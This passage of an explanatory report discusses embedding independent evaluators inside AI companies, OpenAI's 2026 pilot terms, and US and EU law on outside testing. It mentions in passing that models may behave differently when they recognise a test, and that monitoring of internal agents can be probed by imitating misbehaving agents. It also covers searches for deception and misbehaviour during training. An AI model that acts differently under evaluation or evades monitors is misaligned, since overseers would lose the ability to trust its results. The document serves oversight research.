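Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo proposes placing evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees.

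The heads of several AI companies had offered something like this in September 2026. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, also cites posts by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

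The signatories welcomed the offers but set five minimum conditions. Evaluators must be independent and control their own reports. No AI company may own them or do other significant business with them, and no payment may depend on their findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their methods, findings and terms. Any redactions should be temporary and made only for reasons such as security or privacy. Evaluators need protection from lawsuits and loss of funding if they report unfavourable findings. They should also have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

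*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. It recommends that evaluators start by examining how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended.

However, generous access doesn't guarantee a useful result, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. An evaluator could have a desk at Alder's developer, read 500 pages about its monitoring system and talk to everyone who built it, yet still not know whether it works. To find out, the evaluator would have to imitate a misbehaving agent many times and count how often the system detected the misbehavior. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)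 similarly proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) also reports doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, and the non-profit Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot, which can be compared with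 the letter's conditions.

| Condition in the letter | Terms of Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Several organisations | OpenAI chose four |
| Openness about methods, access and findings | Transluce can publish which access OpenAI refused, but no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
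| Protection from retaliation | Transluce can take disputes to a board committee; it mentions no protection from lawsuits |
| Access equal to senior staff's | OpenAI provides a handful of models and selected tests, and decides on requests for more |

Transluce says this isn't employee-level access. The ban on publishing results about internal models is especially limiting, because Transluce will have access to at least one and the public has no other way to check it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see them.

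Mowshowitz (2026) reports Apollo's terms with OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

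Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule could easily discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

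Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked much like contract work. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work, but as a possible takeover target it is in a weak position to judge OpenAI independently.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary, but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. His view seems fair. The evaluators will see far more than the public can, and they can publish many of the limits on their work, which will help readers judge the reports.

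### What the law requires

In the US, companies mostly choose whether to let outsiders test a model before release. CAISI tests models by agreement with their developers. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presented its November pilot as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The federal government can still act against a particular model, as it did in June when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, but that order wasn't part of a regular system of testing.

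California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how they assessed catastrophic risks and what part outside evaluators played. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. *Frontier AI Auditing* rates the law as fully covering information security and partly covering misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems. The law doesn't cover social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

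The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues interpret "appropriate" access as at least AL1 but acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement.

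### Arguments over mandatory vetting

Under a mandatory system, a developer would have to let an approved outsider test a powerful model before releasing it. Some proposals, including Amodei's, would also let the government block the release.

Much of the case for giving evaluators a legal right of access comes from the weaknesses of voluntary testing. A careless company may skip outside evaluation and release its model sooner than a careful one that invites evaluators. With a legal right of access, evaluators wouldn't have to worry about being invited back, and a company couldn't quietly withdraw when the findings looked bad. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules on access, company responses and follow-up checks could make AI companies deal with risks more consistently.

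Opponents can argue that a bad evaluation system might be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly designed rules could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than people. For example, a company whose model had passed a weak test might use the certificate to defend itself in court. There may also be too few qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports much more auditing, but lists expanding it quickly without losing quality among the main challenges, and warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise.

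Vetting would also delay useful products. A developer that waits 20 business days before each of four releases a year would wait 80 business days in total, or about 16 weeks, unless testing overlaps with its other preparations. These delays would be hardest on small companies. A power to block releases could also be misused, and June's order against Anthropic gives critics a reason to worry.

A rule that applied only to releases would miss some of the most serious risks. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell, so a check before public release wouldn't have covered it. Any mandatory system would need to include powerful models that companies use internally. This would be harder to enforce because outsiders may not know these models exist.

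Lawmakers could also require outside testing without giving anyone a veto. They could set a minimum testing time for the most capable models, make the terms public, and require companies to answer each serious finding in writing, with security details removed. A company could still release a model against an evaluator's advice, but it would have to explain why.
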